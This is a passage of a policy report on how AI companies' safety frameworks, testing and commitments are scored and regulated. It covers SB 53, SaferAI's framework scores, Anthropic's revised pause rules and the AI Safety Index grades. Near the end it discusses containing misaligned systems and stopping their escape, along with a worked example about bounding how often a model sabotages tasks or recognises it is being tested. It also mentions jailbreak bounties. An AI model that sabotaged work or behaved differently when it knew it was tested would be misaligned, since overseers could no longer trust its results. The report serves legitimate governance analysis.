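California and New York largely let companies choose their own tests. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", as long as they follow them. This gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI is accused of not assigning risk tiers only because it promised to assign them, and it would be harder to show that a company with a vaguer framework had broken its own rules. The European code is more demanding because it also sets standards for elicitation and independent evaluation.

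The code also gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall under that rule even if nobody was hurt, at least if it involved a model the company sells in Europe.

As of early December 2026, no regulator seems to have announced a penalty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. California's lawsuit is the most important enforcement action so far, although it relies on other laws.

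A company's report should carry somewhat more weight once a court can punish false statements in it. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about whether they are following their own frameworks. It also protects employees who report certain dangers and violations. If a system card falsely stated that a model scored 55.8% without safeguards, an employee with access to the records could show that the figure was wrong, so the company has a good reason to report the score accurately.

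SB 53's rule against false statements gives much less assurance about broad judgements, because it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wrongly concludes that its safeguards are sufficient has probably not broken the rule. Punishing falsehoods may even encourage companies to leave tests out of their reports, because they can't misreport a test they don't mention. The yearly outside audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires from 2028 could help, since an auditor with enough access might notice a worrying result that the company had omitted.

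A $1 million fine is unlikely to influence a company's decision about whether to delay a major release. In Europe, a company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, including for giving the AI Office misleading information. But the public mostly can't read the reports that carry the largest penalties, because the full versions go to the AI Office.

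## How published safety frameworks are scored

Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, so it matters how much the company promises in it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which scores the frameworks of twelve companies out of 100%. They wrote the study at SaferAI, the non-profit that also tested GLM-5.2. They read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, so a company got no credit for tests it runs but hasn't promised to run.

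### From a quotation to a percentage

The study scores frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company decides which dangers to look for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which results would show that it was near the limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and continued testing. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge them. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, which adapted risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking.

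A framework gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 25% if it gives limited information, and 100% only if it meets the criterion in full. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may".

One criterion is whether a company would put its work on hold if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. In the May 2025 version of its policy, which the researchers scored, Anthropic said that if a model in training became too capable for its current security, "we will pause training" until the security had caught up. Anthropic also said it would withdraw a released model if interim measures couldn't reduce the risk enough. But the policy let two executives approve interim measures that it didn't define, and it named no level of risk at which work had to stop. The researchers gave the policy 50% on this criterion, the score for a structured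 approach with important gaps.

The score then has to be weighted. The pause criterion makes up 20% of a group of criteria, the group makes up 65% of its dimension, and the dimension makes up 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325

A perfect pause policy is therefore worth 3.25 points out of 100. Anthropic scored 50% on its policy, so it received about 1.6 points. A reader who thinks willingness to stop matters most in a framework would give the pause policy far more weight.

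Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual ones. For example, xAI also got 50% for pausing, which seems generous because its framework says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and the study marks companies down for such wording.

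### The results

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
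| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best passages combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

SaferAI revised the study in 2026, after Anthropic had replaced its policy, but the scores are still for the old one. SaferAI doesn't seem to have rescored the frameworks since. The scores are probably out of date for other companies too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

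The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best passage for each criterion from any of the twelve. The study's abstract gives this score as 51% instead of 54%, apparently because it uses OpenAI's actual 28% for risk analysis instead of the 39% that the best passages together would earn. On either figure, a typical company could almost triple its score using only what other companies have already written. Amazon, for instance, has nearly three pages on how it protects its systems, and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, promises an external audit every year.

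However, a promise is easier to make when a company is unlikely to have to act on it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the study counts as leading in capability. G42's third place also calls for some caution because SaferAI, as it discloses, helped to write G42's framework.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Moving one company from 50% to 25% on the pause criterion would change its total by 0.8 points, nearly the whole gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and system cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Meta does better with SaferAI because its framework describes specific attack scenarios and covers the monitoring of models after release in more detail.

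### Risk tolerance, unknown risks and oversight

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a company is willing to accept. The study gives an example of how to state one: less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. If Heron's developer published such a figure, outsiders could ask whether its safeguards kept the risk below that level. None of the twelve frameworks gives both a severity and a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high. Every company scored below 25% on this group of criteria.

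The companies did even worse on unknown risks. This part of the score, worth five points of the total, measures whether a company searches before release for dangers that nobody has yet listed. Nine companies scored zero and the other three scored 10% or less. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, promised a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk, but the later version that SaferAI scored does not.

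Independent oversight is meant to stop commercial pressure from deciding safety questions. Banking and nuclear power usually separate the people who assess a risk from those who gain by taking it. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic has a dedicated executive for AI risk, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer makes the decisions or challenges them. Seven frameworks include nothing about internal audit. OpenAI scored 90% for both its internal advisory group and its board committee, since the board can reverse a decision by the company's leaders. But all twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

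### Letter grades and unscored comparisons

In 2024, before SaferAI proposed its own scoring, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI published a rubric for grading frameworks. It has seven broad criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F, but they did not apply it. Broad grades let an expert consider whether a framework works as a whole, but a company can't learn from them what to change. It can learn that from SaferAI's narrow criteria, which also makes them easier to game, because a company can add the missing sentence and change nothing else. The AI Safety Index also grades frameworks, as one part of a wider assessment.

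METR compares the policies without scoring them. It lists elements they share, such as when the company will run its tests, who will hold it to account and how it will revise the policy, and quotes what each company says about them. It also notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing only on catastrophe. A single scale hides differences like this. Cohere came last in SaferAI's ranking, with 8%, but it had deliberately left out risks such as self-replicating models, arguing that research on them was still immature. Whether or not Cohere was right, the score doesn't show that the omission was deliberate.

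### What the frameworks say about pausing

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it said it might lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

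In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do. In version 3.4, still listed as current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December, it promises a delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
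- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic worries most about a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Neither promise covers that situation, where the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

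Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defended the new policy and pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. He accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

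One critic replied on the forum LessWrong that this was more than an impression, saying that Anthropic employees had told the critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had said that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

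Anthropic's argument is a good reason to doubt that one developer pausing alone would make the world much safer. It is a weaker reason for dropping the promise in February, because the policy says the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen". Still, the old exception for careless competitors meant the promise was never as firm as its supporters believed.

OpenAI still promises to "halt further development" of a model at its Critical level until it has adequate safeguards. But its framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a similar comparison with competitors in 2025, and Meta's highest threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

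Relative standards allow small increases in risk to add up. Suppose three companies each allow themselves to add up to 10% to the existing risk. If the risk starts at 100 on some scale and each company adds the full 10%, the first raises it to 110, the second to 121 and the third to about 133, though each can truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

### A delay that no clause required

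On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that also sets out principles for AI legislation.

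*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Nothing in the policy's two promises seems to have required this. Like OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay suggests that a company may hold back a model without having promised to. But it was narrower than the pause in Anthropic's old policy, which covered training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, which came amid growing criticism of the company from AI safety advocates.

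### Anthropic's external-review rule

Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that could get past Anthropic's filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. It also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

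The most important addition for outside checking is a rule on external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A full review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Otherwise, Anthropic says it will "work toward" such reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board of directors, can also demand a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

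Reviewers see almost everything, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can publish anything else, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. They can't have a financial interest in the company or be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone who works there. These rules would not exclude the friendships and shared workplace that Gyges objected to in METR's case.

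The rule depends heavily on one judgement by Anthropic. If the company concludes that no model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, neither the compulsory review nor the promises to delay apply. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that threshold in a way that makes it harder to cross. Even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, this would not count if the overall pace was steady or slowing. METR's estimate that AI had made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast therefore wouldn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed, even if everyone accepted it. Anthropic did not concede that it had been crossed but let METR review its autumn report anyway, which is more than the rule requires.

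### How a revision moves a score

Anthropic's change to its pausing commitment was the most controversial in the policy's history, but it would barely affect the company's SaferAI score. If SaferAI gave the current policy zero for pausing and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 34% to about 33%, level with OpenAI. A score of 25% for pausing might be fairer, since the policy still promises a delay in two situations, and that would lower the total by only 0.8 points.

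Less famous changes could affect the score almost as much. The old policy earned all 1.25 points available for specifying how often Anthropic would repeat its tests. It required new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to an existing model. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when a released model is "significantly more capable", but no longer specifies a multiple of computing power. The new freedom for reviewers might earn Anthropic the first marks that any company has received for not interfering with outside findings, but even a perfect score there would add less than 0.2 points.

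Two frameworks changed while Stelling and colleagues were working. The February 2025 version of xAI's framework promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in an emergency. By August, xAI had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind replaced its threshold for AI research, about double the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024, with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also removed the names of the three internal bodies that oversaw its framework. The researchers lowered several scores for both companies and found no clear explanation for the companies' changes.

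Anthropic usually gives reasons for such changes. In October 2024 it stopped specifying that it would use 1% of a model's computing power for elicitation and keep a sixfold safety margin below each threshold. It said that specific methods soon became outdated and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the margin should be. This is plausible, and a more flexible rule may lead to better tests. But a vaguer commitment gives outsiders less to check, so Anthropic would score lower under SaferAI's method however good its reasons were.

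The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. The second request may be harder to meet because Anthropic found its preset capability levels ambiguous in practice.

### Are aviation and nuclear power fair yardsticks?

SaferAI calls its benchmark "aspirational" and says low scores may be natural in such a young field. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. If Heron's developer announced a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster, the figure might be little better than a guess, and its precision could mislead people.

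The usual reply is that AI companies can't safely learn in the same way, because an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control might leave no chance to correct the mistake. A company would therefore need good risk management before the first disaster. This is a strong argument for high standards, but the methods for meeting them are still missing.

The comparison is fairer for some dimensions than for others. In governance, the best passages combined would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Other industries have long had boards, internal auditors and risk officers, and a company can appoint them without any new science. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 12% and 15%, well below G42, even though both have the resources of very large corporations. They may have such arrangements and not mention them in their frameworks, but that omission would be easy to fix.

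The best passages together would score only 39% on risk analysis. This may be partly because nobody yet knows how to link a test score to a probability of catastrophe, so it seems unfair to blame a company for falling far short of a nuclear operator in this area. It is still reasonable to ask the company to name the outcomes it considers intolerable, as Meta does, and to give a rough range for how likely they are, with its reasons.

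A framework's purpose also matters. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn to manage risk and those that let outsiders hold it to account, and they think current frameworks are better suited to the first purpose. Vague wording does little harm in a framework meant for internal learning, because staff can revise it as they find out what works. But under SB 53 and the European code, regulators now rely on these frameworks to judge whether companies are managing their risks. For that use, it is more reasonable to compare them with aviation and nuclear power standards, at least on who decides, who checks and what happens when a safeguard fails.

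## The AI Safety Index: expert grades for company practice

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute tries to grade a wider range of behaviour than SaferAI, which scored only what companies promise in their frameworks. This range includes how companies test their models, how they treat whistleblowers and what harm their products have done. The institute collects evidence on each company and asks outside experts to turn it into letter grades.

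The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit founded in 2014, according to La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026). It promotes AI policies in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, gives grants, and runs public campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. When the Summer 2025 grades came out, its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, said they showed that self-regulation wasn't working. He called for legally binding safety standards like those for medicine, food and aeroplanes. Low grades therefore support a case the institute already makes, although outside experts decide the grades.

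### How the institute produces the grades

The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition, mainly based on their models' positions on the Arena leaderboard in April and their continued investment in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time.

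The institute then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public sources, such as system cards, research papers, interviews with company leaders, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not.

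The institute's grading sheets show what it found about all nine companies on each indicator. They also summarise relevant laws and standards, partly so that reviewers wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits of disclosure. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent the sheets to the reviewers the same day.

Five of the seven reviewers are AI researchers: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. The others are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter grade per domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could weigh human uplift trials most heavily in risk assessment while another put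 more weight on independent review.

To combine the grades, the institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Suppose four reviewers gave the developer of the invented model Heron a B, a C+, a C and a D for risk assessment:

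(3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 2.08

That score would count for one-sixth of the developer's overall result. The institute publishes the averages and some of the reviewers' comments, but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

The published results fit a simple rule for turning scores back into letters, which is that a company gets the highest grade whose value it has reached. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 earns a C+ because a B- needs 2.7. The rule makes small changes look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ in Winter 2025 to a C in Summer 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (One passage of the 2026 report still gives OpenAI a C+, but the scorecard shows a C.)

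### What the Risk Assessment domain measures

The Risk Assessment domain is the most relevant to dangerous-capability testing. It has six indicators, three for the company's own tests and three for checks by outsiders.

| Indicator | What the institute looks for |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Systematic tests before release, especially for weapons, hacking, self-improvement and deception |
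| Elicitation | A clear account of how the testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Human uplift trials | Controlled experiments with people, using a model without safety filters |
| Independent review of evaluations | Outside experts who check the company's tests and its interpretation of the results |
| External testing before release | Qualified outsiders with good access and the freedom to choose their methods and publish |
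| Bug bounties | Rewards for outsiders who find ways to make the model behave unsafely |

The institute says this domain covers assessments that companies have carried out, not their stated commitments, but reviewers can grade only what companies disclose. The elicitation indicator measures how clearly a company explains its methods for drawing out a model's abilities, so a developer could spend months on this work and get no credit if it disclosed nothing.

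Bug bounty programmes differ greatly between companies. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose universal jailbreak got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five of its biology questions. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, including ones that lead to "rogue actions". xAI's programme covers ordinary security flaws but excludes the model's behaviour, so it does little to reveal dangerous capabilities. The institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

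Reviewers grade the domain as a whole against a fixed scale, and can add a plus or minus.

| Grade | Quality of the tests | Outside involvement | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive and state of the art, with strong validity and reproducibility | Independent review | No serious potential for harm |
| B | Robust, with good validity and elicitation | Limited | Well controlled |
| C | Partial, with uneven validity or elicitation | Little | Mostly controlled |
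| D | Fragmented, with weak validity and elicitation | None | Poorly controlled |
| F | No credible assessment | Not specified | Uncontrolled |

An A in the last column requires "no serious harm potential", which depends on the model more than on the testing. Strictly speaking, a company couldn't get an A if it ran excellent tests, discovered that its model was very dangerous and reported this honestly. A company's grade could also fall as its models became more capable, even if its testing stayed equally good.

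### Where "three of seven" comes from

The Future of Life Institute published its first index in 2024, covering six companies. The second edition appeared on 17 July 2025 (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). In that edition, the institute made the widely repeated finding that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. The other four companies covered were Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

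The institute based the finding on evidence it gathered between 24 March and 24 June 2025, mainly from the companies' own documents. It also used safety benchmarks, media reports, independent research and a 34-question survey. xAI released Grok 4 too late for it to be included.

The institute's summary of the findings doesn't define "substantive". The grades suggest that a company could do some testing without it counting as substantive, since the reviewers gave Meta a D for risk assessment and gave an F only to xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu.

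The reviewers didn't think that even the three stronger companies tested well. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. One reviewer, who had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time", complained that companies usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk it was supposed to measure. Stein-Perlman had made much the same criticism of the companies' reports a month earlier.

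### How the testing grades have changed

The institute has published two editions since then. Its home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition as current on 2 December 2026. The table gives the Risk Assessment grades from the last three editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | C+ |
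| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | D | F |
| Mistral | Not included | Not included | F |
| Evidence collected until | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |

Every company from the Summer 2025 edition except Meta got a better grade that winter. The Future of Life Institute reported that more companies had run internal and external tests, and that xAI and Z.ai had shared more about their work. But the reviewers still thought that the tests covered too few risks, that companies did too little to check whether results held outside the test, and that the outside evaluators weren't truly independent. They wanted Google DeepMind to test under more realistic conditions, including noisy and adversarial ones, and to stop hand-picking and paying its evaluators.

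Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B in that edition even though its testing had become weaker in one respect. It had led the domain in the summer partly because it was the only company to run biology trials with human participants, but the institute noted in the winter that the company's latest round of testing included no such trial.

Most of the grades then fell in Summer 2026. Z.ai's grade probably fell because it had reported so little about testing GLM-5. The fall from B to C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain, because the Future of Life Institute says the leaders maintained their documented testing and praises OpenAI's external testing in particular. The reviewers may have become stricter as the models became more dangerous. Two members had also left the panel, and Trager had joined. Because each reviewer's grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell which of these mattered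 most.

The institute did not update its count of companies that report substantive testing. On the Summer 2026 evidence, the nearest equivalent would be four of nine: the original three plus Meta, which had published a detailed report on Muse Spark. xAI would be a fifth, but the reviewers found large gaps in its testing. The sheet for this domain used xAI's card for Grok 4.1, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 with wider coverage in April.

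### The Summer 2026 results

The table shows the overall results and five of the six domains. The sixth, existential safety, had the lowest grades of all.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | C | B- |
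| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while Mistral came last in its first appearance. The three failing companies are spread across the United States, China and France. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the companies' weaker promises rather than their tests. It presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

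All of these grades predate the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, and the fuller reports that xAI and Z.ai published in August.

### What the reviewers criticised about testing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, but for somewhat different reasons. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for the breadth of its tests and its varied external testing. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for automated research, deception and misalignment. Google DeepMind was slightly behind because its model cards were less detailed.

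OpenAI's reputation for broad testing needs some qualification. It reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, yet the institute criticises only Meta, and not OpenAI, for leaving them out.

The reviewers criticised the leading companies mainly for three omissions. The first was the lack of human uplift trials on the flagship models, which one reviewer called "a big threat vector". Anthropic had run uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and reported one with Claude Mythos Preview, but the institute graded Claude Opus 4.7. Google DeepMind pointed to the Active Site trial, which had included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's system cards had mentioned no randomised uplift trial since the one for GPT-5. The complaint therefore fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose earlier trials gave it at least some recent evidence of how much its models help people.

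The second omission was independent review of the companies' own tests. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" and Google DeepMind for having no formal audit. They were also wary of external testing that the developer pays for. But METR wrote a critical review of Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6 that spring, so the lack of a review for Opus 4.7 understates how much outside scrutiny Anthropic was receiving.

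The reviewers thought that companies paid too little attention to the risks of using a new model inside the company. The institute recommends that OpenAI, whose outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished late, assess those risks before broad internal use. It also says that no other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, although the institute's grading sheet gives the timing of Meta's tests. The index gives companies little reason to improve on this, because its indicator for dangerous-capability evaluations concentrates on public releases. The institute says that companies disclose too little about internal use for the indicator to cover it more fully.

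One reviewer had a more basic objection, that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly, didn't discuss how they chose the risks, and were "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The reviewer may have been thinking of the lawsuits over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are a reason to study other harms as well, but they don't show that tests for weapons or hacking are poor. The criticism about choosing risks is stronger, because a reader can't judge whether a company's tests cover the main dangers without knowing why it chose the risks it tests for.

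### Why the overall grade says little about testing

Risk assessment makes up only one-sixth of a company's overall score. The rest depends partly on matters unrelated to dangerous-capability tests, such as watermarks on AI-generated images, military contracts and whether the company answered the institute's survey.

The three leaders show the effect. They have the same letter for risk assessment, so their overall order comes almost entirely from the other domains. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI can be roughly reconstructed from the letters:

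| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Current harms | B- | C | 0.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | 0.4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| Governance | B | C | 1.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | 0.6 |

The differences add up to 2.7 points, an average of 0.45 across the six domains. The actual gap is 0.38; the two figures differ because each letter grade covers a range of scores. Anthropic's biggest advantage is in governance, which includes legal structure and whistleblower protection. The reviewers slightly preferred OpenAI's testing to Anthropic's, which a reader could not tell from the overall grades alone.

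Z.ai finished two places above xAI overall, even though it got an F for risk assessment and xAI got a D-. xAI also did slightly better on safety frameworks. But Z.ai got a C- for current harms and xAI got an F, a difference of 1.7 points that outweighed both of xAI's advantages. The reviewers criticised xAI because its Grok chatbot had reportedly produced sexual images of children and fake nude pictures of real people. Those failures are grave, but they are not evidence of which company had tested more carefully for help with weapons or hacking.

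If OpenAI had received a zero, an F, for risk assessment and kept its other scores, its overall score would have fallen to between 1.8 and 1.9. It would still have finished third, far ahead of Meta. The overall score can also stay nearly the same while a company's risk assessment grade changes. Anthropic's overall score stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 in the latest three editions, while its risk assessment grade rose from C+ to B and then fell back to C+.

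The Risk Assessment grade is therefore the best place to start for a reader who wants to know about testing. But the grade is coarse, since a C+ covers every score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and half of the domain's indicators concern outsiders rather than the company's own tests. For a specific question, such as whether a company tested a helpful-only model for biological risks, the grading sheets are much more useful than any letter grade.

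## How plans for existential risk are judged

Existential safety got the lowest grades in the Summer 2026 index, with no company above a D+. The Future of Life Institute grades it separately from testing because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Testing a current model gives some idea of what it can do today, but doesn't show what its developer would do with a successor that was better at AI research than the developer's own staff, and perhaps better at hiding its aims than they were at discovering them. A company could test every current model carefully and still have no idea how to control such a successor.

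Several of the nine companies expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within two to five years. The institute argues that a failure at that stage could be irreversible, so a company needs a plan before it has AGI.

### What the institute asks for

The domain's four indicators are a company's monitoring of the models its own staff use, its published safety research, its support for outside researchers, and its strategy for very advanced AI. The strategy needs to cover alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people intend, and control, which means containing it if alignment fails.

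| Part of the strategy | What the institute wants to see |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | A detailed technical plan "highly likely to solve" the core problems very soon, with ways to detect a misaligned system and stop it escaping |
| Halting | Clear criteria for stopping development or release |
| Security | A roadmap to defences against terrorists and well-resourced states, finished before critically dangerous systems exist |
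| Governance afterwards | Protection against insiders who might use the system to seize power, and a way to share the benefits if AI replaces most workers |
| Numerical bounds | A stated limit on the chance that alignment or control fails |

The institute found no public numerical bound at any of the nine companies. Such bounds are hard to establish. Suppose Heron's developer wants to show that Heron sabotages fewer than one task in 1,000. To claim this with 95% confidence, it would need about 3,000 independent trials with no sabotage, since 0.999^3,000 is just under 0.05. But if Heron did a million tasks a day, it could stay under that bound and still sabotage hundreds of them. Lowering the bound to one a day would take about three million clean trials, and even those would prove little if Heron recognised them as tests.

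An A on the institute's scale requires "quantitative safeguards", and a B requires technical methods likely to prevent catastrophe. A D means the plan is vague or incomplete. A company gets an F if it has no credible strategy. It can also get one for increasing the risk of catastrophe, so in principle a company could publish a long plan and still fail because of what it was building.

### The evidence behind the grades

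The table shows what the institute had found by June 2026. The list of research papers covers work that might plausibly help prevent large-scale harm. Stein-Perlman began the list, and the institute extended it to the end of May.

| Company | Grade | Strategy for very advanced AI | Monitoring of internal use | Safety papers since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
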